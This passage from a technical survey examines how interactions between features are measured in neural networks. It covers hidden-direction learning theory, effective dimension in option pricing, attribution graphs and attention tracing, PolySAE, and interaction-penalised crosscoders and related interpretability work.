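Later work showed that these limits come largely from using every example only once. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the target y = He₃(z), where z is one unknown direction among 5,000 dimensions. With 15,000 examples per step, gradient descent found the direction in two steps when it used the same examples twice, and learned nothing when it used fresh ones. Reusing the data in effect transforms the output. The average of y·z is zero, so y is not linearly correlated with z, but the average of y³·z is 324. The result disproves a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how much reuse could help. It does not extend to targets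 that are even functions, such as He₄(z), whose direction neither method found.

In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) allow any transformation of the output and define a leap through the subspaces that a learner discovers, so its definition does not depend on rotation. This generative leap is never larger than the isotropic leap. When it is k, about d^(k/2) samples are enough (or d, if k is less than two), and they prove that a broad class of efficient methods cannot succeed with substantially fewer.

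The product of twenty Gaussian variables has an isotropic leap of twenty, but its generative leap is at most two, as it is for every polynomial. The variables can be detected from the size of the output, because if y is the product, the average of y²(z₁² − 1) is 2 rather than zero. The sign of the same product contains no information about size. Its generative leap is twenty, so learning it requires about d¹⁰ samples. No rotation of the variables lowers this leap, but Damian and colleagues prove that almost every linear map, including those that only slightly disturb the right angles between the variables, reduces it to two or less.

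Damian and colleagues also describe a target for which finding the right axes may be the main difficulty. It is the sum of the squares of r − 1 variables plus the sign of the product of all r. The squares reveal the space that the r − 1 variables span, but rotating the axes within that space doesn't change their sum. The sign does depend on the individual axes, and Damian and colleagues conjecture that the number of samples needed to find them grows exponentially with r.

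### Effective dimension in finance

Practitioners in finance have long rotated their variables to weaken interactions. The fair price of an option is the average of its discounted payoff over random paths of a share price. A path with 32 time steps requires 32 independent Gaussian numbers, so the payoff is a function of 32 variables. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation averages over random points, while quasi-Monte Carlo uses points spread very evenly, especially in single coordinates and small groups of coordinates. Owen explains that the quasi-Monte Carlo method works best when low-order terms dominate.

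*Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, by Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen, studies problems with up to 360 variables. It defines the effective dimension (in the superposition sense) as the smallest r for which terms of order r or less account for 99% of the variance. According to Owen, one of the problems was 99.96% additive, so its effective dimension was one, and a harder problem was about 94.1% additive. A related measure, the mean dimension, is the average order of the terms, weighted by their variance.

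The obvious way to build a path is to use one Gaussian number for each time step in turn. A Brownian bridge uses the first number for the end of the path, the second for the midpoint, and later ones for finer details. The two constructions differ by a rotation of the Gaussian inputs. In *Fast Orthogonal Transforms for Pricing Derivatives with Quasi-Monte Carlo*, Irrgeher and Leobacher treat the bridge as one of many such rotations. Both constructions produce paths with the same distribution, so ordinary Monte Carlo is equally accurate with either.

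*Pricing and Risk Management with High-Dimensional Quasi Monte Carlo* (Bianchetti, Kucherenko and Scoleri, 2015) compared the two constructions for four options with 32 time steps. The last column shows how many times fewer paths quasi-Monte Carlo needed with the bridge to reach 1% accuracy.

| Option | Variance at order one: step by step → bridge | Mean dimension: step by step → bridge | Saving from the bridge |
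|---|---|---|---|
| European (depends on the final price) | 68% → 100% | 1.40 → 1 | 10 times |
| Asian (depends on the average price) | 71% → 88% | 1.38 → 1.13 | 5 times |
| Double knock-out (worthless if the price leaves a set range) | 22% → 70% | 8.5 → 1.63 | 10 times |
| Cliquet (adds up capped gains from each step) | 100% → 89% | 1 → 1.19 | needed 10 times more |

The European option depends only on the final price, which is determined by one variable in the bridge and by all 32 in the step-by-step construction. The cliquet option adds up a separate payment for each step, subject to a minimum that almost never applies, so it was already additive in the step-by-step construction, and the bridge introduced interactions.

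Wang and Sloan (2011), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods in Financial Engineering*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. If one construction is best for a particular option, then every other construction is best for some other option. They advise finding good coordinates for an easy problem and reusing them for harder problems that resemble it. For options on the arithmetic average of prices, they took the coordinates from the simpler geometric average, and these worked well in all their tests, including some where the standard constructions lost their advantage.

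## What does a claim of low-order interaction between dictionary features assert?

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector as b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, so the rebuilt vector has order one in the features by definition. The effect of the same features on the model's next word may have a much higher order, because many nonlinear layers lie in between. Anyone making a claim about order therefore has to name the function as well as the variables. Researchers report order for several functions, and some of the low orders follow from the method and would appear in any network.

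### Attribution graphs

A language model keeps a vector for every position in the text, and each layer adds something to these vectors. Attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that breaks this computation down into an attribution graph. Most nodes are features, and each edge is the contribution of one node to another. The method has four steps for a given prompt.

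1. Replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders. A transcoder has sparse features and a linear decoder, like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. In Anthropic's version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.
2. Run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position) and the numbers by which it divides its vectors to normalize them. Freeze both at the recorded values.
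3. Add the transcoders' errors on this prompt as constants, so that the new model's output matches the original exactly.
4. Keep the active features and calculate the edges. The edge from s to t is a_s·w_st, where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st measures how strongly the vector that s adds affects the direction that t reads.

The value of feature t before its threshold is then the sum of its incoming edges:

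h_t = Σ_s a_s·w_st

The sum includes the words of the prompt and the error terms as sources. It is exact because every operation between a_s and h_t is linear. The decoder multiplies a_s by a fixed vector, an attention head with a frozen pattern takes a weighted average with constant weights, and normalization becomes division by a constant. The result is therefore additive whatever the original network computes.

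Other papers use the same construction. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) notes that transcoders and attention outputs form a strictly linear graph for a given input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also freezes which features are on, so the whole model becomes linear around the input. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate circuit for each image and states that it assumes roughly additive contributions.

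The parity of twenty bits shows how little additivity on a single input implies. The network with one hidden layer that we saw earlier computes it as R(s) − 2R(s − 1) + 2R(s − 2) − …, where s is the number of 1s and R(t) = max(0, t). On a string with three 1s, only the first three neurons are active. If we keep those three on and the rest off, the output becomes

s − 2(s − 1) + 2(s − 2) = s − 2

which is an additive function of the bits and gives the correct parity, 1. On a string with four 1s, the same procedure gives 4 − s, which is again additive and correct. But each bit now lowers the output, whereas before it raised it. If we use the formula for three 1s on a string with four, it predicts 2 instead of 0.

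A function of order twenty can have a separate additive formula for each input. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere. For the function to be low-order across prompts, a single low-order formula would have to fit many of them.

The part of each edge that carries over from prompt to prompt is the part of w_st that bypasses attention. But with millions of features, almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the largest weights hard to interpret. The weights became easier to interpret when they also took into account how often both features were active, but the result then depends on the collection of texts used.

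### Interactions in which features switch on

The sum h_t is additive, but the feature's activation is not, because the feature stays at zero until h_t passes a threshold. For two 0/1 features, R(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is their AND. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 has order one, and the activation has order two. On a prompt where both inputs are on, the graph contains two edges of weight 1 and a constant of −1. On a prompt where only one is on, the AND feature does not appear because it is inactive. Neither graph shows an interaction on its own, so we can find it only by comparing them.

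Thresholds limit what a feature can compute in a single step. Suppose a feature should switch on whenever two digits add up to 5. Its value before the threshold is a sum of one term for each digit, so

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both values on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

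Claude 3.5 Haiku gets around it by using intermediate features that work like a lookup table. For 36 + 59, one feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, and it feeds into features for sums ending in 5. If there were one such intermediate feature for each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, only one would be active at a time, so any function of the two digits would be additive in them. The interaction would then lie entirely in the step that activates the right feature. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the lookup feature also weakened and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

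Interactions can also work through features that stay inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Because the suppressed features are inactive, attribution graphs omit them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour can miss interactions too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and adders. To reproduce the output, a circuit needs all inputs of an AND gate or an adder but only one input of an OR gate. The smallest circuit therefore omits the OR gate's other inputs, which makes the gate look like an ordinary single connection.

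In autoencoders that keep only the k largest scores, whether a feature is active depends on the scores of all the others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that graphs between such autoencoders predict feature activations after an intervention far better when the top k are selected again from the predicted scores. The additive part of the graph was therefore useful for predicting scores, and much of the error came from treating the set of active features as fixed. In a further test, however, the more accurate activations gave less accurate predictions of the model's behaviour.

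The size of an effect also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an", because the next word should be "accountant". Where a model failed, multiplying its "accountant" features by five made "an" much more likely. When they froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the same change hurt as often as it helped. The "accountant" features work partly by activating other features that promote the article.

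How far the additive edges remain valid away from their prompt has to be measured. Ameisen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of actually removing it. They also made the same changes in the frozen model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed most in size, and they suspect the frozen normalization is the cause. If so, the difference comes from an interaction, because the original model's normalization divides by a number that depends on all the features at once.

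### Pairs of features in attention

Freezing attention patterns leaves unexplained why a head attends where it does. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the head attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap. A head computes a score for each pair of positions from the vector at the position that is looking (the query side) and the vector at the position it might look at (the key side). If autoencoders split the two vectors into features with activations aᵢ and bⱼ and directions dᵢ and eⱼ, the score becomes

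score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ·(dᵢᵀWeⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

where the matrix W belongs to the head. Every term in the double sum is a product of two features, so the score has order two at most. With 200 active features on each side it is a sum of 40,000 products, which researchers can sort by size.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

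Another example is close to a pure interaction. Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and if we replace "yellow" with "red", it answers "No". If the fruit is either a banana or a strawberry and the color is either yellow or red, the answer is a parity of two bits, since changing either the fruit or the color reverses it. The two prompts differed in which heads carried the edges from the "banana" features, and the edges alone did not make clear why the answers differed. One group of heads attends more strongly when fruit and color match, and another when they clash. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

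The score has order two, but the attention pattern can have a much higher order. A head computes a position's weight by raising e to the power of that position's score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all available positions. Since e^(x+y) = e^x·e^y, contributions that add in the score multiply in the weight, and the divisor brings in the features of every other available position. The head then multiplies the weight by the information it copies, which also depends on features. Kamath and colleagues note that their method doesn't automatically explain the competition between positions. To identify the heads behind each edge, they also replaced transcoders with autoencoders at every layer, so contributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear.

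*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small number of interpretable components in the same scores. A small number is always enough, because if a head compares vectors of 128 numbers, we can write W as a sum of at most 128 terms, each the product of one query direction and one key direction. This greatly reduces the number of pairs, but each term still has order two.

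In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the variables. Dozens of attention components can influence a single edge, so they retrained existing models to use as few attention connections as possible. After retraining, GPT-2 used 0.22% of these connections with almost the same prediction error. But the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

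### PolySAE and the Starbucks feature

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, count order in yet another function, the rebuilt activation vector. They keep the encoder of a sparse autoencoder and add products of features to the decoder:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ aᵢaⱼaₖdᵢⱼₖ

Each pair and each triple of features has its own direction, and training sets λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

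A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many for separate directions. Koromilas and colleagues therefore form weighted sums t₁, t₂, … of all the features and let the decoder use these sums, together with the squares and cubes of the first few (typically 64). Written out, the decoder is

h ≈ b + Σᵣ (tᵣpᵣ + λ₂tᵣ²qᵣ + λ₃tᵣ³sᵣ)

where pᵣ, qᵣ and sᵣ are learned vectors, and qᵣ and sᵣ are zero beyond the first few sums. This function has order three in the features but order one in the sums, as with the powers of weighted sums that made xyz additive. The sums are hard to interpret because each can mix thousands of features.

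Their main example is Starbucks. Let x₁ = 1 if a "star" feature is active and x₂ = 1 if a "coffee" feature is active, and suppose the activation contains an extra direction for the brand when both are present:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₁x₂d₃

This has order two. If we give the dictionary a third feature for Starbucks, x₃ = x₁x₂, the same vector is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃, which has order one. The interaction has moved from the decoder to the encoder, which must now detect the brand.

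Koromilas and colleagues consider the dedicated feature a loss because it hides how the concept is made up of simpler ones. They also argue that an additive decoder cannot distinguish the brand from the co-occurrence of stars and coffee. But a product term can fail to distinguish them too. If a text about a film star drinking coffee activates both features as strongly as a text about the brand does, the decoder adds the same x₁x₂d₃ in both cases. A dedicated feature can distinguish the two texts if their original activations differ.

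They trained both kinds of autoencoder on four language models with up to 2 billion parameters, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. To test the features, they classified texts by the single feature that differed most between two classes. With the product terms, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on a scale up to 100, rose by about 8 points on average, but the rebuilding error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. So the products recovered little structure that an additive decoder had missed, and mainly changed which features training found.

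The strength of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both features were active, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features, so the interactions do not simply reflect which features often occur together. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and gave about 12% of them (8,550) a high score for forming a sensible combined concept.

In a steering test, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations. When the features were for Canada and oil, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline. The combined concept became more likely in 71% of 324 cases. But they added dᵢ + dⱼ, without the product term, so the test supports the choice of single directions more than the interaction itself.

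### Exchanging dictionary size for order

We can repeat the Starbucks step for any number of pairs. Suppose a response depends on 1,000 features and all their pairs:

f = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The 1,000 original features form 499,500 pairs. If we make each product xᵢxⱼ a feature of its own, we get a dictionary of 500,500 features in which f is additive. Both descriptions have the same 500,501 weights, counting the constant, and can express the same functions. If twenty of the original features are active, we compute f from those twenty features and their 190 pairs in the small dictionary, or from 210 active features in the large one.

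Replacing pairwise interactions with new features does not reduce the work of checking every part of the model for danger. The small dictionary requires checking 1,000 features and 499,500 pairs, and the large one requires checking 500,500 features. A claim of low-order interaction can therefore reduce the work only if the dictionary did not have to grow in proportion to the number of interactions it absorbed.

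A dictionary of a million features, which is a realistic size today, can include every product of up to two features from a set of 1,413 simpler ones, or of up to three from a set of 181. A response that is additive in a million features can therefore contain every possible three-way interaction among 181 simpler features.

In practice, a dictionary would include only the pairs that matter. Among the 10,000 most active PolySAE features, Koromilas and colleagues found 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction, about 0.6% of all pairs. Giving each of these its own feature would add far fewer features than including every pair, but it would still increase the dictionary from 16,384 to 308,745 features, about nineteen times its original size.

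### Low order near the output

At the end of a language model, a matrix converts the last vector h into a score for every possible next token, called its logit. Apart from a final normalization, the logit of a token is w·h, where w is a fixed vector for that token. Suppose we keep or remove the contributions aᵢdᵢ of several features, with sᵢ = 1 for "keep" and h₀ for the rest of the vector. Then

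w·h = w·h₀ + Σᵢ sᵢaᵢ(w·dᵢ)

which is additive for any directions dᵢ, including randomly chosen ones. Ma and colleagues prove the general version: if the rest of the model is linear apart from a constant, the first-order residual is zero. In their experiments the residual fell towards the output in eight of nine comparisons, and it did so just as often for random rotations of the features.

Low order at this point therefore provides almost no information about the dictionary or about how the model reached its answer. A model may use all its layers to compute the parity of twenty bits and then write the result along one direction. In the last layer's features, the answer will have order one. Low order in an early layer's features would be more informative, because the remaining layers could have combined those features in complicated ways.

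The order of an interaction between features also depends on which response is measured. Suppose the log-odds of a certain next word are −4 and two features each raise them by 2. The effects add in the log-odds but not in the probability, which is 1.8% with neither feature, 11.9% with either one and 50% with both. Adding the two single-feature effects would predict 22% with both. If a separate fair coin toss decides whether each feature is kept or removed, the first-order residual is zero for the log-odds and 14% of the variance for the probability.

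### Conditions for a testable claim

For most of these methods, the form of the calculation already limits the order.

| Method | Variables | Function | Held fixed | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Active features on one prompt | A later feature's value before its threshold | Attention patterns, normalization, errors | One by construction |
| Tracing of attention scores | Features at two positions | One head's score | Normalization, errors | At most two by construction |
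| PolySAE | All features, on any input | Rebuilt activation vector | Nothing | At most three by construction |
| Subset tests of Ma and colleagues | Sixteen keep-or-remove bits on one prompt | The model's response | The rest of the activation vector | Measured |

Only in the last row could the order have turned out high. An experiment can contradict a claim of low order only if the claim specifies the following:

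- the dictionary and its size, since another training run may produce different features
- the layer, and how much computation remains after it
- the response, such as a logit, a probability or a later feature
- the range of inputs, including any artificial combinations of features that the test creates
- what the test freezes
- the tolerated error, and whether it applies on average or to every input

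For example, one might claim that for a particular dictionary at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a single additive function of the features predicts the log-odds of the correct answer on new prompts from a given set. The function would have to leave at most 5% of the variance unexplained, with attention free to change. This claim is much stronger than saying that each prompt has its own additive function, because the function's weights must be the same for every prompt.

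An average error of 5% is not good enough for checking features one by one for safety, because a combination of features could still have a large effect on rare inputs. The error bound has to hold for every input in the range.

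## Does the measured order change when the dictionary changes?

Researchers can test how much an interaction depends on the dictionary by keeping the network fixed and changing only the features they use to describe it. They have done this by rotating learned features at random, by penalising interactions while training a dictionary, and by calculating new directions from the network's gradients.

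### Keeping and removing sixteen features

Ma and colleagues ran their subset tests on one layer each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six tasks were copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun after a short biography, recalling a fact, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and comparing two numbers. The response was the logit of the right answer, and in most tasks they subtracted the logit of a wrong answer from it.

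Removing a feature's contribution aᵢdᵢ left the rest of the activation vector in place, including the part the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so keeping all sixteen features gave exactly the model's ordinary response. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues drew 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of features at random, fitted an additive function to the responses for 256, and tested it on the other 128. Their estimate of the first-order residual is the average squared error on the test subsets, divided by the variance of the response.

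The median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082 for each of the eighteen combinations of model and task, with 1,000 prompts per combination, so individual effects explained most of the variance in all of them. But a substantial interaction can still leave a small residual. Suppose the response is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one and 3 with both. The joint effect is then 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects. The best additive approximation predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the residual is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 0.05.

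### Rotating the features

Other directions might have given equally small residuals at these layers. As a comparison, Ma and colleagues replaced the sixteen contributions with sixteen mixtures of them, using random rotations that preserve both the space that the contributions span and their total. For example, three contributions δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ could become

(2δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃)/3, (2δ₁ + 2δ₂ − δ₃)/3, (−δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃)/3

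whose sum is again δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃. Keeping everything or removing everything leads to the same two activation vectors as before, and only the vectors in between differ.

Learned features had a lower median residual than rotated ones in all eighteen settings. The rotated residual was typically about twice as large, but the gap varied widely, as these seven settings show.

| Model and task | Learned features | Rotated features | Prompts on which learned features did better |
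|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Mistral, subject and verb | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, copying | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Llama, pronouns | 0.1089 | 0.1488 | 87% |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The last row is practically a tie. The comparison used 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations per prompt, and the choice of prompts affected the results. Over all 1,000 prompts, the residual for Mistral's pronouns was 0.049, twice the value in the table.

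A rotation can create interactions even where each feature acts alone. Suppose the response depends only on δ₁, but nonlinearly. A test that keeps or removes δ₁ uses only two of its values, and any function of one two-valued variable is additive. In the rotated test, the amount of δ₁ in the vector is (2s₁ + 2s₂ − s₃)/3, where the switch sⱼ is 1 if mixture j is kept and 0 if it is removed. The square of this amount contains products of the switches, so curvature in one learned feature becomes an interaction between mixtures. The lower residuals of learned features therefore suggest that their directions partly line up with the directions along which the response curves.

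However, random rotations are a weak baseline. In most settings pairs account for most of the residual, so a quadratic function is a reasonable model of the response. If that function bends upwards as much as downwards, the best rotation removes all its pairwise products, while a random rotation of sixteen directions leaves them, on average, with 8/9 of the largest variance that any rotation could give them. (This comparison includes rotations that change the total. Rotations that preserve it have only 105 adjustable angles for 120 pairs, so even the best of them could not generally remove every product.) The learned features therefore did better than a basis that is close to the worst for such a response, but how far they are from the best basis is unknown.

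The layer mattered at least as much as the basis. For three of the tasks, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison at several depths, and the learned features had the lower residual in all 33 cases. But the residuals of both learned and rotated features fell towards the output, often steeply. Mistral's residual for copying dropped from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24, and the median drop across the nine combinations of model and task was about threefold. The exception among the learned features was copying in Llama, where the residual rose from 0.200 to 0.256. Someone who compared a dictionary from an early layer with one from a late layer could easily mistake this effect of depth for better features.

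The residual also depends on how many features are tested and how much of each contribution is subtracted. In Gemma 3 1B, going from six features to twenty raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. Hundreds of features may be active at once, and the residual for all of them could be higher still. Subtracting only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings. Each result also applies only to its own prompt, since each prompt had its own sixteen features and its own fitted function.

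Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders trained for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. They counted how often the additive function was wrong about whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the response. The share of these mistakes had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the first-order residual, depending on the task, but only −0.11 to −0.01 with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Choosing the dictionary that reconstructs activations most accurately is therefore not a reliable way to get one whose features combine additively.

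### Adding pairs

With sixteen features, adding pairwise terms raises the number of coefficients from 17 to 137. Ma and colleagues measured the benefit by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on the test subsets, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect. Pairwise terms improved rank fidelity in all eighteen settings, raising the average from 0.9782 to 0.9959. The subset with the highest predicted response falls short of the best test subset by 2.7% of the range with the additive function and by 0.5% with the pairwise one.

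A function with more coefficients might predict better whatever the extra terms are. To control for this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples, and the pairs gave better predictions in all eighteen settings. This rules out the number of coefficients as the explanation. It is weaker evidence that triples matter less than pairs overall, because the control included only 120 of the 560 triples.

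The published estimates probably understate how much the pairs explain. By the standard formula for a least-squares fit with p coefficients and n responses, estimation multiplies the error on new cases by about 1 + p/(n − p − 1). For n = 256, this factor is 1.07 for the additive function and 2.16 for the pairwise one, so about half of the error that remains after adding pairs comes from estimation rather than from higher-order interactions. By the same formula, the pairwise error should be 3.3 times as large with 160 fitting subsets as with 256, and Ma and colleagues measured a factor of 3.4.

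Additivity failed much more clearly in a steering experiment. Ma and colleagues took sixteen published feature directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and added 1,024 combinations of them to the model's activations while it answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They measured the share of correct answers as the response. The additive function had a residual of 0.64 and a rank fidelity of only 0.5874. Adding pairwise terms lowered the residual to 0.39 and raised the fidelity to 0.7790.

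The gain was uneven across subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Additive functions are a special case of pairwise functions, so the best pairwise function is always at least as good as the best additive one. The loss in law must therefore come from estimating too many coefficients. We can't compare the residual of 0.64 directly with the earlier ones, because the steering directions acted at sixteen layers instead of one and each answer was simply right or wrong. Scoring answers as right or wrong applies a threshold, which produces interactions even when the logits are additive.

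### Penalising interactions during training

The dictionaries in these experiments already existed, whereas *Interactions between crosscoder features* trains dictionaries to have weak interactions. A crosscoder has a single list of feature activations u_v for all the layers it covers, but each feature has a separate direction in each layer.

The measure of interaction comes from research on compact proofs, in which researchers try to turn an understanding of a network into a short proof that it performs well. Running the network on every input also proves this, but the proof is very long. A shorter proof could treat the features one at a time, and the resulting error measures their interaction. The guarantees from such proofs are still too loose to be informative about a whole model, but the error term is useful even without a tight guarantee.

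A neuron in a feed-forward layer receives the input

b + Σ_v u_v c_v

where c_v is the overlap between the neuron's input weights and the direction of feature v. The feature with the largest |u_v c_v| is the dominant feature of that neuron on that input. Any other feature j interacts with it to the extent of |u_j c_j|, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights and divided by the average size of the layer's activations. The training penalty is λ times the average of |u_j c_j| over all features that are not dominant. If three features contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a neuron, the dominant share is 3/5, or 60%.

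The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features that covers 17 places in the model's four layers.

| Average dominant share | Increase in rebuilding error |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | none |
| 60% | almost none |
| 80% (λ = 1,000) | about 20% |
| 92% (λ = 2,000) | about 25% |

The researchers deleted all but the dominant features at every neuron and measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions remained. In the second layer, a crosscoder trained with λ = 200 retained 63% of what it had achieved with all its features, while the ordinary crosscoder retained 10%. The features of the λ = 200 crosscoder were also about as easy to explain. GPT-4o wrote a description of each one and then recognised 88% of the words that strongly activated it, compared with 90% for the ordinary crosscoder.

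A strong penalty does more damage than the rebuilding error indicates. At λ = 1,000, the error was only about 20% higher, but the crosscoder recovered half as much of the second layer's contribution to the predictions as the ordinary crosscoder did, even with all its features. The dictionary made part of the computation simpler to describe by no longer capturing the rest.

The dominant share is also an imperfect measure of order. If two features each contribute 1 to a neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged, the output is their sum, which has order one, yet the dominant share is only 50%. Keeping just the dominant feature does not make a neuron additive across inputs either. With two on/off features of equal strength, it turns the neuron into an OR, which has order two. The neuron is certain to be additive only if one feature at a time supplies its whole input, because any function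 of mutually exclusive features is additive.

The researchers therefore checked the result with Shapley–Taylor indices, a standard way to divide an output between single features and pairs. These detect actual departures from additivity in a neuron's output. The penalty also shifted the output from pairs to single features by this measure, so it reduced real interactions and not only the quantity it penalised.

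The published feature lists suggest that the penalty may have weakened interactions by splitting general features into versions for different contexts, so that extra features replace the interactions. In the ordinary crosscoder, a single broad feature for conflict and negative dialogue appears in all of the twenty strongest interactions. In the crosscoder trained with λ = 1,000, this feature no longer dominates the list, and the strongest interaction is about a third as large, but more features are near-duplicates. For example, one feature responds to the comma after "Once upon a time" and another to the comma after "One day", and their directions are almost identical (cosine similarity of 0.9992). The twentieth most similar pair has a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.76 without the penalty. The researchers did not test this explanation, but with only 1,536 features available, each duplicate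 takes the place of a feature that could represent something else.

How far the penalty can raise the dominant share also depends on the network. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, but not in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). This transformer represents numbers by sines and cosines, and each neuron uses both. Its rebuilding error rose dramatically once the dominant share passed 60%, whereas a share of 92% had been possible in the story model. All these results apply only to feed-forward layers, because the penalty does not cover interactions in attention.

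### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that calculates a basis from the network instead of training a dictionary. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that a suitable linear map could separate them. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, taking two steps in each layer.

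1. Find the directions along which the activations vary most, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
2. For many inputs, calculate how strongly each direction affects each feature of the next layer. Rotate the axes to the singular vectors of these gradients, which are perpendicular directions sorted by their total squared effect. Drop the directions that have no effect.

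A small linear map shows why singular vectors might help. Suppose two inputs a and b produce the outputs 2a + b and a + 2b. Each output depends on both inputs, which makes four links. If we describe both the inputs and the outputs by their sum and difference, the output sum is 3(a + b) and the output difference is a − b, so there are only two links. In a real network, the gradients differ from input to input and the method has already fixed the directions of the next layer, so a perfect match is usually impossible. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their choice as a guess and have not proved that it gives the fewest links.

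A feature that depends on k earlier features can have order at most k, so having few links limits the order. But the number of links is not the same as the order. This small map has order one in both descriptions, while the parity of three bits has order three with only three links.

Bushnaq and colleagues counted the necessary links by removing as many as possible, smallest first, while keeping the network's performance within a set limit. They compared their basis with principal components, which are the directions from step 1 alone. In five networks trained on modular addition, the new basis needed fewer links across the attention layer in all five but across the feed-forward layer in only three. In five small image classifiers, the new basis needed fewer links in all five. One of these classifiers kept its accuracy with 25 links between each pair of layers, although its two hidden layers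 have 60 neurons each. The method also isolated a direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, whereas principal components spread the distinction over several directions.

The new basis helped less in language models. In GPT-2 small, between 80% and 95% of the links could be removed in either basis, with a slight and noisy advantage for the new one. The advantage was consistent in TinyStories-1M, an even smaller model, but the features were not easier to interpret in either model. In their forum summary, also called *The Local Interaction Basis*, the researchers described the outcome as "mostly a negative result". They suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, in which case no basis could separate the features.

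### Methods that followed

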